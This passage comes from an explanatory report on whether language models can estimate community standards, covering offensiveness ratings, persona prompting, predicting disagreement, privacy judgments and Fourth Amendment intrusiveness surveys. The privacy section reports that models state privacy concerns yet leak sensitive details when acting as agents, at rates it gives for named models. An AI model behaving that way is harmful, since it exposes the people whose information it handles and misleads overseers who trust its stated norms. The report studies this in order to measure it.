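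The choice of jury can matter more than the predictions. Suppose everyone in the group targeted by a remark finds it offensive, but only one in five other people does. On a jury of twelve with two members of that group, about four jurors would find the remark offensive. With six members of the group, about seven would. A system that predicted every juror perfectly could therefore reach opposite majority verdicts, depending on the jury.

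Gordon and colleagues had 18 moderators of online communities choose juries. The moderators' juries were more diverse than the dataset's raters, which changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives one answer for everybody.

That accuracy applies to people whose earlier ratings are in the data. Orlikowski and colleagues' results suggest that such a system would do much worse with a new juror if it knew only their age, sex, race and education. A verdict from a jury labeled "six Black women" is therefore a prediction about six particular raters, and how well they represent other Black women depends on how the dataset's creators recruited them. The main advantage of jury learning is that it makes visible the choice of whose views count, which a majority vote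 leaves to the makeup of the rater pool.

### Whose ratings models match

Early studies disagree about whose judgments of offensiveness models match most closely. *NLPositionality* (2023) examined "design biases", which arise when developers' choices make a system work better for some people than for others. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) reports that *NLPositionality* found models' judgments closest to those of Asian Americans. Two other studies used the POPQUORN dataset. One found models closest to White people and women, but *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) found no such closeness to women.

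Alipour and colleagues used about 220,000 ratings from five datasets to test two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The only difference between groups they found in all five datasets was that the models' ratings correlated less with Black raters' averages than with White raters'. In POPQUORN, for instance, GPT-4o mini's correlation was 0.42 with Black raters, 0.48 with Asian raters and 0.67 with White raters.

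Much of this gap could come from the number of raters. White people gave about seven of the nine ratings on a typical POPQUORN comment, and an average of seven ratings contains less noise than a single rating. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* ratings when *r* is the reliability of one:

reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If *r* is 0.29, as in POPQUORN, the reliability is 0.74 for an average of seven ratings, 0.45 for an average of two and 0.29 for a single rating. Correlations fall in proportion to the square root of reliability, so a model that correlated at 0.67 with averages of seven ratings would correlate at about 0.52 with averages of two and 0.42 with single ratings, even if it matched both groups equally well. All five datasets had fewer Black raters than White raters, so this problem would make models seem to match Black raters less well in each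 one. It can't explain all the results, since in one dataset both models matched Hispanic raters slightly better than White raters, although there were far fewer Hispanic raters.

Alipour and colleagues also found that ethnicity and gender explained very little of the variation in whether a model's rating matched a particular person's. A statistical model using only those characteristics had a pseudo-R² (a rough measure of how much it explains) of 0.015. Adding how much people disagreed about the comment, how strict the rater was and how close the rater was to the group's average raised it to 0.213. However, they calculated these extra factors from the same ratings. If Black raters are stricter as a group, adjusting for strictness also removes part of the difference between groups.

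Occhipinti and colleagues' study is newer and handles the number of raters better. They tested 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. Eleven were base models, trained only to continue text, and twelve were instruction-tuned models, trained further to follow requests, as chatbots do. They compared the full spread of each model's answers with each group's, scoring a perfect match 1 and the worst possible match 0.

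Without a profile, the models matched White and college-educated raters best, and matched men and women about equally. The average gap between White and Black raters was 0.047 for the instruction-tuned models, equivalent to moving about 19% of the answers by one point on a five-point scale. When the researchers compared groups with equal numbers of raters, the gaps shrank, but the order of the groups stayed the same for the instruction-tuned models. The closer match with college-educated raters resembles the small gap that Patel and colleagues found in judgments of legal reasonableness.

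Models' average ratings can be accurate even when they don't match those of particular groups. In *StereoTales* (2026), models and people rated how harmful 1,580 stereotypes were. The models' average was only about 0.11 points below people's, but the models used the highest rating about a third as often and disagreed with one another less than people did. Despite their lower average, they rated stereotypes about gender as slightly more harmful than people did.

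### Answering as a member of a group

If a model's ordinary answers are closest to those of White graduates, a researcher can easily try persona prompting, such as telling the model to answer as a Black woman who left school at 18. This helps only if the model's ratings move in the right direction and by about the right amount.

In Occhipinti and colleagues' tests, they often did neither. The table gives their results for offensiveness, converted to points on the five-point scale.

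| | Group's actual difference from the average rater | Change in instruction-tuned models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| White | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Asian | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| Women | +0.01 | +0.16 |
| Men | +0.02 | −0.02 |

The models overstated the difference for Black raters and produced one for women, whose ratings were almost exactly average. Telling an instruction-tuned model to answer as a Black person lowered its score for matching Black raters' answers by 0.074, compared with giving it no profile. The corresponding drops were 0.035 for women and 0.087 for Black women.

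Exaggeration alone wouldn't cause this loss, because a model that started at the overall average and moved up by 0.32 points instead of 0.21 would still end up closer to Black raters than if it had not moved. The loss would make sense if the instruction-tuned models already rated the comments as too offensive, so that any increase made the match worse. Occhipinti and colleagues' other results support this explanation. The more a profile raised a model's offensiveness ratings, the worse the match became (correlation −0.93). The models' politeness ratings started too low, and profiles that raised them usually improved the match, even when the group's own ratings weren't above average.

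Profiles can also help with a single comment. For the one about restrictive laws, the male profile raised Llama's match with the men from 0.76 to 0.91, and the female profile raised its match with the women from 0.64 to 0.67. But with the female profile, Llama gave almost no weight to the highest rating, which one of the four women had chosen, so it answered as if all women agreed. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) calls this flattening, and found evidence of it when comparing four models with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups.

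More detailed rater profiles don't solve the problem. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested five small open models with every combination of the available characteristics. For toxic comments, four of the five did best with one to three characteristics, and none did best with all eight. Mistral-7B's kappa rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt gave the rater's politics and whether the rater was LGBTQ. For offensive comments, three of the five models did best with no profile, and race was the only characteristic that sometimes helped.

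The improvements are probably smaller than they look, because eight characteristics make 255 combinations, and the best of 255 results will usually beat the baseline partly by luck. The finding that long profiles hurt performance is more convincing. There are 70 ways to choose four characteristics but only eight ways to choose one, so by chance alone the best result would be more likely to come from a profile with four characteristics than from one with a single characteristic.

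### When a model's estimate beats a few people

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, reached a much more favorable conclusion. They used 120 comments that at least 50 members of the relevant group had judged toxic or not. They asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find the comment toxic, instead of asking them to play a member of the group. A single estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's judgments. It was also more accurate than one person's estimate of the group's view, even if that person belonged to the group.

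This result follows from how noisy a few judgments are. Suppose 60% of women find a comment toxic. One woman's answer puts the figure at either 0% or 100%, so it is off by at least 40 percentage points. The typical error of an average of *k* women's answers is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / *k*)

which is about 24 points for four women. A model can therefore equal four women while being wrong by 24 points on such a comment. That is a poor estimate for a court that wants to know what a community thinks, but it is no worse than what many datasets provide, since Aroyo and colleagues say most rating projects use only three to five raters per item.

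The conflict between Amin and colleagues' results and those of Occhipinti and colleagues is smaller than it seems. Occhipinti and colleagues asked models to give a group member's answer, while Amin and colleagues asked them to estimate a percentage for the whole group. The same difference appeared with everyday behavior, where models were better at estimating people's average ratings than at giving their own verdicts. Amin and colleagues also tested larger models and measured only the average, whereas Occhipinti and colleagues' score also drops when a model gets the spread wrong.

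The two studies largely agree about where models are weak. Amin and colleagues tested a model on the DICES data and found that its error grew as groups became smaller or more specific, and was larger for Black raters than for White raters. In the other study, most models were worse than people at estimating how men's and non-binary people's views of the same comment differed. A model's estimate of what a small minority thinks therefore calls for much more caution than its estimate of what women in general think.

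### Predicting how people will split

Researchers have also tested whether systems can predict disagreement. The main competition is LeWiDi (Learning With Disagreements). Its 2023 edition covered hate speech, misogyny and offensive language. The 2025 edition, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. Its results therefore apply to offensive language only by analogy.

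Fifteen teams took part. They could predict how the raters of an item would split, what each rater would say, or both. The three best teams first predicted each rater's answer and then added up the answers. The winning team gave a language model as many of a rater's earlier answers as possible. These examples greatly improved its predictions, while demographic details made almost no difference. Information about nationality and ethnicity did help another team, which used an older and smaller type of model.

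The best results were still modest on some tasks. The winning system was wrong 28.9% of the time when predicting whether a particular person would find a reply ironic, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common answer. It did better on sarcasm, where its average error was 16% of the length of the scale, compared with 24% for the most common answer. Every rater in the final test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test whether any system could predict ratings by new people.

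A model that reasons before answering might capture disagreement better, since it could consider several points of view. Ni, Fan and colleagues tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025), using five datasets, one of which contained hate speech. They compared ordinary chat models with and without an instruction to reason step by step. They also tested DeepSeek's R1 models, which had been trained to reason at length using problems with one correct answer, such as math problems.

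As with moral scenarios, asking the model what share of people would choose an answer worked far better than asking it repeatedly and counting its answers. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between predicted and actual shares for items on which a third to a half of raters disagreed with the majority.

| | No examples in the prompt | Five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
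| Ordinary models, no reasoning | 26 | 24 |
| Ordinary models, step-by-step reasoning | 21 | 24 |
| Models trained to reason | 25 | 26 |

The models trained to reason did worse than ordinary models in 82% of matched comparisons on these items, although the average differences were only a few points. The size of the errors from both kinds of model is more worrying. Someone who knew only that these items were divisive could answer "50%" every time and never be off by more than 17 points. The models did worse than that because they often failed to predict that people would be divided. On a random sample of the hate speech posts, the disagreement predicted by a small model trained on human ratings correlated with actual disagreement at 0.55, compared with an average of about 0.37 for the reasoning models.

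Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the written definition and treated it as one that everyone would apply in the same way, while the other model took people's different backgrounds into account. Amin and colleagues independently found something similar in newer models. With reasoning turned on, models tended to judge whether a comment met a definition of toxicity instead of estimating how many people would call it toxic. This is useful for applying a rule, but in a community-standards test it substitutes the model's own judgment for an estimate of what people think.

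### When targets and bystanders disagree

Suppose most members of an ethnic group find a word deeply insulting, while most other people consider it harmless slang. Even if a model predicted both reactions accurately, someone would still have to decide whose view should determine whether the word is offensive.

One reason to give more weight to the targets' ratings is that people who have heard a word used against them are more likely to know its history, recognize coded versions of it and notice when members of the group are using it among themselves as a joke. Outsiders can miss offensive language and can also flag harmless language. Aroyo and colleagues cite research showing that bias against African American English passes from human raters into hate speech detectors, so a system meant to protect Black people can end up penalizing the way some of them talk. The argument for relying on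 targets' knowledge is an example of what philosophers call standpoint epistemology, the idea that what people are in a position to know depends partly on their place in society.

The other part of the case is that the targets of offensive language bear most of the harm, while a majority vote lets people who bear almost none of it decide whether it counts. A small group would lose nearly every such vote, however strongly its members felt. Courts that ask how a reasonable woman would see workplace conduct accept some version of this argument.

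Those who favor the wider public can reply that a ban on a word binds everyone, so everyone should have a say in it. If one group's reaction settles the matter, speakers must predict how people they may know little about will react. The targets also disagree among themselves. The POPQUORN data suggest that a person's ethnicity is a poor guide to how they will rate a given comment, so "the view of the group" may be the view of whoever speaks for it. Sometimes it isn't clear who the target is. A gay reader may find the comment about God's law offensive, while a religious reader may be offended by its removal. American obscenity law also deliberately uses the average person as its standard, not the most sensitive one.

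Much of this dispute comes from using one rating both to measure how much a word hurts the people it is aimed at and to decide whether to punish or remove it. Those people's own answers are the best evidence of the hurt, and averaging in bystanders' answers makes the estimate worse. The interests of speakers and other readers also count when deciding whether to punish or remove the word. Davani and colleagues make a similar distinction when they warn that a group's tendency to find more content offensive does not by itself mean that moderation policies should differ for that group. They also decline to treat any cultural group's labels as more correct than another's. That is reasonable for a dataset, but a court or platform has to reach a decision, and the legal test may already specify whose perspective to take.

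The case for using a model is weakest when the test does specify the targets' perspective. Models' estimates are least reliable for small and specific groups, and telling a model to answer as a member of the group can make its answers worse. Amin and colleagues, who are more optimistic about models than most, add that the people affected by some high-stakes decisions should take part directly, even if a model could estimate their average opinion more accurately. Someone who is told that a slur is acceptable may want to know that a member of the targeted group was consulted.

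## Privacy judgments of people and models

Whether people object to a disclosure depends on how sensitive the information is, who passes it on, who receives it and on what terms. A model may therefore correctly classify medical records as sensitive and still misjudge whether a particular person should see them. Models estimate people's average privacy ratings of a text fairly well, but there is weaker evidence that they can judge whether a particular disclosure was appropriate. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether models' judgments about police searches match the public's expectations.

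### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls her account of privacy contextual integrity. On this account, keeping information private does not mean keeping it secret. It means that the information flows only in ways that fit what people expect in that context. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges*, list the five parameters that describe a flow. The least familiar is the transmission principle, the terms on which information passes from one party to another, such as confidentiality or consent. In this example, only the recipient changes:

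| Parameter | First flow | Second flow |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A patient | A patient |
| Sender | Her doctor | Her doctor |
| Recipient | A specialist who is treating her | Her employer |
| Information type | A diagnosis of depression | A diagnosis of depression |
| Transmission principle | In confidence | In confidence |

Most people would expect the first flow and object to the second. But if a panel were asked only how sensitive a diagnosis of depression is, it would have to give the same answer for both.

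Contextual integrity conflicts with the third-party doctrine behind *Smith v. Maryland*. The U.S. Supreme Court had already applied that doctrine in 1976, when it held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the bank's records about him. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*, the Court reasoned that a person who reveals his affairs to someone else takes the risk that the other person will tell the government. Under contextual integrity, the flow of information from customer to bank is different from the flow from bank to police, and accepting the first does not imply accepting the second. The Court moved closer to this view in *Chatrie*, its 2026 decision on phone location data. According to Best Lawyers, the Court rejected the government's argument that people who let Google collect their location have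 "shared" it and given up any expectation of privacy.

Researchers can turn the theory into a test by varying one parameter at a time. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023) used 98 short scenarios that varied the type of information, who collected it and what they used it for. It compared how far people agreed that each scenario met their privacy expectations with models' estimates of that agreement. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2024), in *Privacy Bias in Language Models*, propose auditing a model by the gap between its rating of how appropriate an information flow is and the expected rating. Auditors still have to obtain the expected rating, which surveys show is difficult.

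### How intrusive people find police searches

In *Rating the Intrusiveness of Law Enforcement Searches and Seizures*, Slobogin and Schumacher (1993) asked 217 people to rate the intrusiveness of 50 police techniques, most of them from Supreme Court cases. Only 25 participants were from the general public, all from Gainesville, Florida. The rest were students, including 61 law students in Australia. Ratings differed significantly between the four groups.

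Jacobi and Jaeger (2024), in *Katz's Imperfect Circle*, had 118 American adults rate 15 of these techniques again, along with five that use newer technology. They chose the 15 because court precedent on them had not changed materially since 1993. Participants rated each from 0 (not at all intrusive) to 100 (extremely intrusive). Some of the results were:

| Police action | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
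|---|---|---|
| Read a person's diary | 91.3 | 14.9 |
| Search a bedroom | 87.3 | 16.4 |
| Look through bank records | 86.4 | 17.5 |
| Fly a camera drone 400 yards above a backyard | 80.6 | 21.9 |
| Identify someone with facial-recognition glasses | 60.9 | 31.6 |
| Go through garbage in opaque bags | 57.7 | 30.5 |
| Question someone on a sidewalk for ten minutes | 46.4 | 28.3 |
| Inspect the outside of a car in public | 36.0 | 30.8 |

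People's judgments conflict most clearly with the courts over bank records. People found a search of these records about as intrusive as a search of a bedroom, which is at the core of what the Fourth Amendment protects, but the third-party doctrine gives bank records no such protection. The conflict is milder for garbage, because people rated a search of it only a little above the middle of the scale. In *California v. Greenwood* (1988), the Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in trash they leave at the curb.

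Across the 15 older techniques, Jacobi and Jaeger found no significant correlation between people's ratings and Supreme Court precedent (r = −0.28, p = .32). With so few techniques, a correlation must exceed about 0.51 in either direction to be significant, so the test could have missed a moderate relationship. People's ranking of the techniques had changed little since 1993.

The standard deviations also matter for a test of what "society" recognizes as reasonable. People largely agreed about diaries and bedrooms but disagreed much more about facial-recognition glasses, so the mean of 61 for the glasses describes few people's views well. A court could say with some confidence that society objects to police reading diaries, but it would have less basis for saying what society thinks of the glasses.

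A defender of the courts can object that intrusiveness is the wrong thing to measure, because travelers may find an airport search intrusive and still expect it. Intrusiveness and expectation are also separate questions in disputes over searches of phones and laptops at the border. One federal appeals court concluded that travelers don't expect agents to search all the data on their devices, while other courts have doubted that travelers find such searches any more intrusive or surprising than searches of their other belongings. *The Perceived Intrusiveness of Searching Electronic Devices at the Border* therefore measured both in a survey of about 300 adults. The objection shows that intrusiveness ratings alone can't settle whether something is a search, but it is a weaker defense of rulings that rely on claims about people's expectations without survey evidence.

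People's ratings also fit contextual integrity. Hazel and Slobogin (2021), in *'A World of Difference?'*, found that people considered police access to genetic information at least as intrusive as searches of bedrooms, text messages or emails. Where the information was held (the sender, in the terms of contextual integrity) influenced the ratings more than the type of genetic information or the police's reason for wanting it.

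Judges and the public differ for several possible reasons. *Why Courts Fail to Protect Privacy*, which reports on a survey of 1,200 people about 18 police practices, notes that judges are older, richer and more often white and male than the population. They also usually know what the police found, which can make a search look more justified than it did beforehand. A model that reads the case file would also have this information. Jacobi and Jaeger (2025) argue that judges are likely to mistake their own expectations for society's, and propose that courts use survey research instead. In *The Role of Empirical Scholarship in Fourth Amendment Privacy Jurisprudence*, Scott-Hayward, Fradella and Eastwood examined how lawyers' briefs and court decisions used such research and found that few courts had embraced it.

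Learning survey results can change people's expectations of privacy. In a second experiment, Jacobi and Jaeger gave participants eight scenarios in which police obtained information stored by a new technology. Each scenario said that 23%, 51%, 74% or 89% of society believed people could reasonably expect privacy in that information. Participants reported stronger expectations of privacy when told any of the three majority figures than when told 23%, but their expectations did not clearly differ among those three figures. If courts relied on a model that estimated the share at 55% when it was really 40%, publicizing the estimate might make it more accurate by raising people's expectations.

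### Two studies that seem to conflict

Two 2025 studies reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether models can stand in for people in judging privacy. Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes concluded in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* that models accurately capture the average view, while Wu and colleagues concluded that they don't.

Meisenbacher and colleagues took 25 texts from each of ten collections, including online reviews, tweets, work emails and posts about mental health. They had 677 people from 45 countries rate 20 texts each on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). Each level had a written description. Thirteen models rated all 250 texts five times on the same scale.

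People agreed poorly with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39. Their comments suggest they were partly answering different questions. One participant always chose "harmless" if the writer couldn't be identified, whatever the text revealed. Another thought posts about mental health were more private than reviews because of the topic. The models' explanations were more uniform and nearly always covered both how sensitive a text was and whether someone could identify the writer.

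The models agreed with the average rating far more than people agreed with one another. As with everyday behavior, this is partly because averaging removes individual disagreements. A model's agreement with individual participants was only about as high as that between two participants. Some of the average ratings show what the models got right:

| Type of text | People | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.2 1B |
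|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 1.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 1.7 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Work emails | 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Requests for legal advice | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Mental health forum posts | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Reddit confessions | 3.3 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| *All ten collections* | *2.4* | *2.2* | *3.6* |

GPT-4.1's average ratings for the ten collections have a correlation of 0.97 with people's, but this mainly shows that the model rates confessions as more private than reviews. It could do much worse at distinguishing between texts within a collection. For example, it gave all 25 tweets the lowest rating.

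Meisenbacher and colleagues also report that models tend to overestimate how private texts are. This is true of the 13 models taken together, but only because of the four smallest, which averaged between 2.9 and 3.6. The seven commercial models averaged about 2.3, slightly below people's average of 2.4. There is therefore little reason to expect a large model to be too cautious overall.

Wu and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied how people imagine a reasonable person) gave raters a more complicated task. They took 90 scenarios from PrivacyLens, a collection of everyday tasks that involve private information, such as answering an email or summarizing a meeting. GPT-5 was instructed to protect privacy and wrote a reply for each scenario. Ninety-four Americans each rated five replies, answering three questions about helpfulness and four about privacy. Five models answered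 the same questions five times for every reply.

Alpha was 0.36 among people, almost the same as in the other study. It was 0.78 among the models and between 0.88 and 0.98 across repeated runs of the same model. But the rank correlations between the models' average ratings and people's were only 0.24 to 0.68.

| | Meisenbacher and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 250 texts, from reviews to confessions | 90 replies to privacy-sensitive tasks |
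| Task | Rate how private the text is | Rate how helpful the reply is and how well it protects privacy |
| Scale | One five-point scale with each level described | Six five-point scales and one yes-or-no question |
| People per item | About 55 | About 5 |
| Agreement between people (alpha) | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Agreement between models (alpha) | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The number of raters explains part of the difference, because an average of five ratings is much noisier than an average of 55. If we treat 0.39 and 0.36 as the reliability of a single rating, the earlier formula for averages gives a reliability of 0.97 for 55 ratings and 0.74 for five. Even a model that predicted the true average opinion perfectly would then correlate at only about 0.86 with Wu and colleagues' averages, compared with 0.99 with Meisenbacher and colleagues'.

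The limit could be even lower, because Wu and colleagues' alpha covers questions about both helpfulness and privacy. If the reliability on one privacy question were 0.15, for example, the highest possible correlation would be about 0.68, the same as the best result they report. But noise alone is unlikely to explain correlations as low as 0.24.

High correlations were also harder to achieve in Wu and colleagues' study because its material varied less. Meisenbacher and colleagues' texts ranged from reviews to accounts of mental illness, so their average ratings differed widely. In Wu and colleagues' study, every scenario involved private information and every reply came from a model told to protect it. Participants judged that the reply mostly or completely followed privacy norms in 78% of their ratings, so a model had to detect small differences between replies to achieve a high correlation.

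Some of the models also had problems unrelated to the raters. When asked whether each reply respected personal privacy preferences, Qwen-3 always chose "agree", so its answers didn't distinguish better replies from worse ones. In one scenario, all five participants noticed credit card details that Mistral, the smallest model, missed. GPT-5 had written the replies it rated, which might have inflated its ratings.

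The two tasks also differ in how much context they gave, which contextual integrity predicts would matter. Meisenbacher and colleagues asked about the text alone, with no recipient or purpose, whereas Wu and colleagues asked raters whether certain information belonged in a particular message. In one case, GPT-5 included children's names in a request to a childcare support network. Three of the five participants thought this violated privacy norms, while the other two accepted it because the names were relevant to the request.

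Participants did not clearly agree more about shared privacy norms than about their own preferences. At least two participants chose opposite ends of the scale for 30% of replies when asked whether the reply respected privacy norms, compared with 11% when asked whether it respected their own preferences. A court may therefore not get more agreement by asking people what society expects instead of what they themselves want.

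The studies support using large models to estimate how sensitive people find different kinds of text on average. They give much less support to letting a model decide whether a particular disclosure was appropriate. It is unclear how much less, because no one has had 55 people rate each of Wu and colleagues' replies.

### Showing a model how people judged the same case

A model might do better if it could see how people had judged similar cases. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as sending emails for a user. Models generated the scenarios and two possible messages for each, and 599 people then provided 3,516 annotations of 1,350 message pairs. The annotators marked whether each message leaked sensitive information or omitted something the task required, chose the better message and explained their answers.

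| Question | Pairs of annotators who agreed | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Which message is better? | 78.1% | 0.61 |
| Does this message leak sensitive information? | 78.4% | 0.56 |
| Does it omit relevant information? | 75.8% | 0.12 |

Kappa for omissions was low mostly because omissions were rare. Annotators marked only 16.5% of messages as omitting something, so chance alone would produce 72% agreement, not far below the actual 75.8%.

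People agreed more about leaks in this study than the alphas in the other two might suggest, but the study's design made agreement easier. Tamber and colleagues kept a pair only if three models all judged that at least one of its messages leaked information, which removed many borderline cases. Annotators could revise their first answers after seeing an AI-written comparison of the messages. The researchers also removed annotators whose explanations were consistently poor. The agreement figures therefore describe careful annotators judging fairly clear cases.

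Tamber and colleagues then used four recent models as judges to rate messages in place of people. They compared the models' ratings with their own careful labels of 60 messages. The table gives average kappas with those labels.

| Annotations shown to the model judge | Leaks | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Those for the other message in the pair | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Those for both messages | 0.59 | 0.47 |
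| *Majority answer of the annotators, without a model* | *0.62* | *0.39* |

The second row is the fairer test because the judge in the third row could partly copy people's verdicts on the message it was rating. Seeing annotations of the other message improved all four judges on leaks but only two on omissions. With 60 messages, a single judge's kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.2, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The benchmark is also the researchers' own opinion. A larger panel from the relevant community would be a better benchmark for a community-standards test.

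The annotations also made the judges agree more with one another. When they rated new messages for leaks, the average kappa between two judges rose from 0.47 to 0.71. This is weaker evidence of accuracy, since judges given the same annotations would probably agree more even if the annotations were wrong.

Models can also learn from annotations in advance. Tamber and colleagues trained a small open model, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, on the annotators' preferences and leak labels. Its accuracy in predicting people's leak labels for new scenarios rose from 49% to 82%. Always answering "leak" would probably have been right a little under 60% of the time, so the model did learn something about how people judge leaks. But the scenarios all came from the same process, and the trained model might do less well on scenarios from other sources.

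A more basic limit of showing a model annotations of the same case is that someone has to collect them first. A company that needs to check thousands of versions of a message could ask a few people about two of them and let a model judge the rest. A court facing a new kind of surveillance has no such annotations, and if it collected them, it could use people's answers directly.

### Recognizing privacy norms and following them

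A model that recognizes a privacy norm may still break it when doing a task. Wu and colleagues report that in *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, models could identify private information in simple multiple-choice questions but revealed sensitive details when summarizing a meeting. Cheng and Wang (2025), in *(How) Can LLMs Enhance Privacy Research?*, found that models often expressed more concern about privacy than people did, yet shared more information in realistic scenarios. People show a similar gap between stated concerns and behavior, which researchers call the privacy paradox.

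Newer models still leak information. In Tamber and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 did so in 23% of scenarios, and in 15% when told to protect privacy. For Claude Opus 4.7, the rates were 34% and 23%. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers selected scenarios in which other models had leaked information. They also relied on model judges to count the leaks. Still, even if a model correctly answers a survey question about whether it should keep a customer's secret, a company can't assume that it will.

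### Models and the Fourth Amendment

No published study appears to have tested models on the police searches that Slobogin and Schumacher or Jacobi and Jaeger asked people about. The closest evidence is Patel and colleagues' study of reasonable quantities, in which models gave longer limits than people did for traffic stops and GPS tracking without a warrant. On the tracking question, the median answer was 2 for models and 1 for people. Patel and colleagues report these medians in days, although the question asked for weeks. A randomly chosen model answer would be higher than a randomly chosen human one about 62% of the time, counting ties as half.

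The evidence is mixed on whether models would also rate police searches as less intrusive than people do. These answers might suggest that they would, but Cheng and Wang found that models often express more concern about privacy than people do. Models may be more protective when a company or another person receives the information than when the police do, but two questions about the police are too few to tell.

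Before the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie*, National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) described giving three legal AI products the briefs and oral argument transcript and asking them to predict the Justices' votes. All three predicted that Chatrie would win, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2. He won 6–3. The experiment covered one case with one run per product, so it provides little evidence about accuracy in general. It also doesn't test whether the products know what the public expects, since they could rely on the Justices' questions and past opinions.

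Researchers could easily run a direct test by asking models how the average American would rate each of Jacobi and Jaeger's 20 police actions, then asking for the models' own ratings. Bank records would be especially informative because the law and public opinion differ so much on them. A model that relied on the third-party doctrine would give a low rating, while one that reflected public opinion would give a rating of around 86. Models may have memorized the published survey results, so researchers would also need new scenarios and a new panel.

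## Changing standards and models trained on the past

Most reasonable-person and community-standards tests are about people today, but a model learns from text that people wrote earlier. How much this matters depends largely on how fast the standard changes.

### Standards that move and standards that stay put

Every May since 2001, the polling company Gallup has asked Americans which behaviors they find morally acceptable. Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors* shows that acceptance of gay or lesbian relations rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022, then fell to 64% in 2025. Acceptance of extramarital affairs barely changed, from 7% in 2001 to 8% in 2025. A model that reflected only the attitudes of 2001 would therefore underestimate current acceptance of gay or lesbian relations but still be right about affairs.

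A trend in community standards can also reverse. Acceptance of gay or lesbian relations rose by about 1.5 points a year up to 2022, and extending that trend would have predicted 77% for 2026. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reported 62%. Repeating the 2022 figure of 71% would have been wrong by 9 points instead of 15. Standards that have long been stable can shift too. Acceptance of birth control had hardly changed since Gallup first asked about it in 2012, but it fell from 90% to 83% between 2025 and 2026.

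Obscenity law depends on attitudes that have moved in both directions. Acceptance of pornography rose from 30% in 2011 to 43% in 2018, but had fallen to 35% by 2025. These figures don't measure *Miller*'s standard directly, since a person can think pornography is wrong and still accept that other adults watch it. They are also national averages, which can stay the same while local communities diverge. Gallup found that Democrats and Republicans had moved further apart on pornography and 11 other issues.

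### Whether court rulings change expectations of privacy

Changing expectations pose a special problem for the *Katz* test. If people learn from courts how much privacy to expect, a court that consults their expectations is only consulting earlier rulings, a problem lawyers call circularity. In *Smith v. Maryland*, the U.S. Supreme Court imagined the government announcing on national television that it would enter homes without warrants. People might then stop expecting privacy at home, and the Court said it would have to ask instead what they ought to expect.

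The legal scholars Matthew Kugler and Lior Strahilevitz tested whether a real ruling has such an effect. In *Riley v. California* (2014), a surprising decision that made front pages, the Supreme Court unanimously held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they arrest. Kugler and Strahilevitz surveyed four samples of about 700 to 1,400 Americans each, one shortly before the ruling and three after it. Participants imagined an arrest and answered questions about eight searches of the arrested person's phone and eight physical searches, such as opening packages in a car.

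| | Two weeks before | One week after | One year after | Two years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation of privacy in the phone (1 to 5) | 2.79 | 3.00 | 2.74 | 2.78 |
| Phone searches thought to need a warrant | 66% | 72% | 66% | 65% |
| Physical searches thought to need a warrant | 48% | 50% | 47% | 48% |

The small rise after the ruling came entirely from the 40% of participants who said they had heard of it, and the rise disappeared within a year. Kugler and Strahilevitz conclude that circularity is weak and short-lived.

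When Kugler and Strahilevitz told participants about the ruling at the end of the survey and asked again, the average expectation among people who had not heard of it rose from 2.83 to 3.67, four times the change that the ruling itself had produced. They had expected this, because people who have just learned something in a survey tend to repeat it back. The same tendency may explain part of Jacobi and Jaeger's finding that people expect more privacy after reading that a majority does.

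The *Riley* surveys measured reactions to a ruling that expanded privacy, and people might react differently to one that reduced it. The surveys also covered only two years, which is too short to detect changes that take decades. Some expectations did change during those two years, though apparently not because of *Riley*. On a five-point scale, people's belief that police would violate reasonable expectations by secretly switching on a laptop's webcam fell from 4.03 to 3.75.

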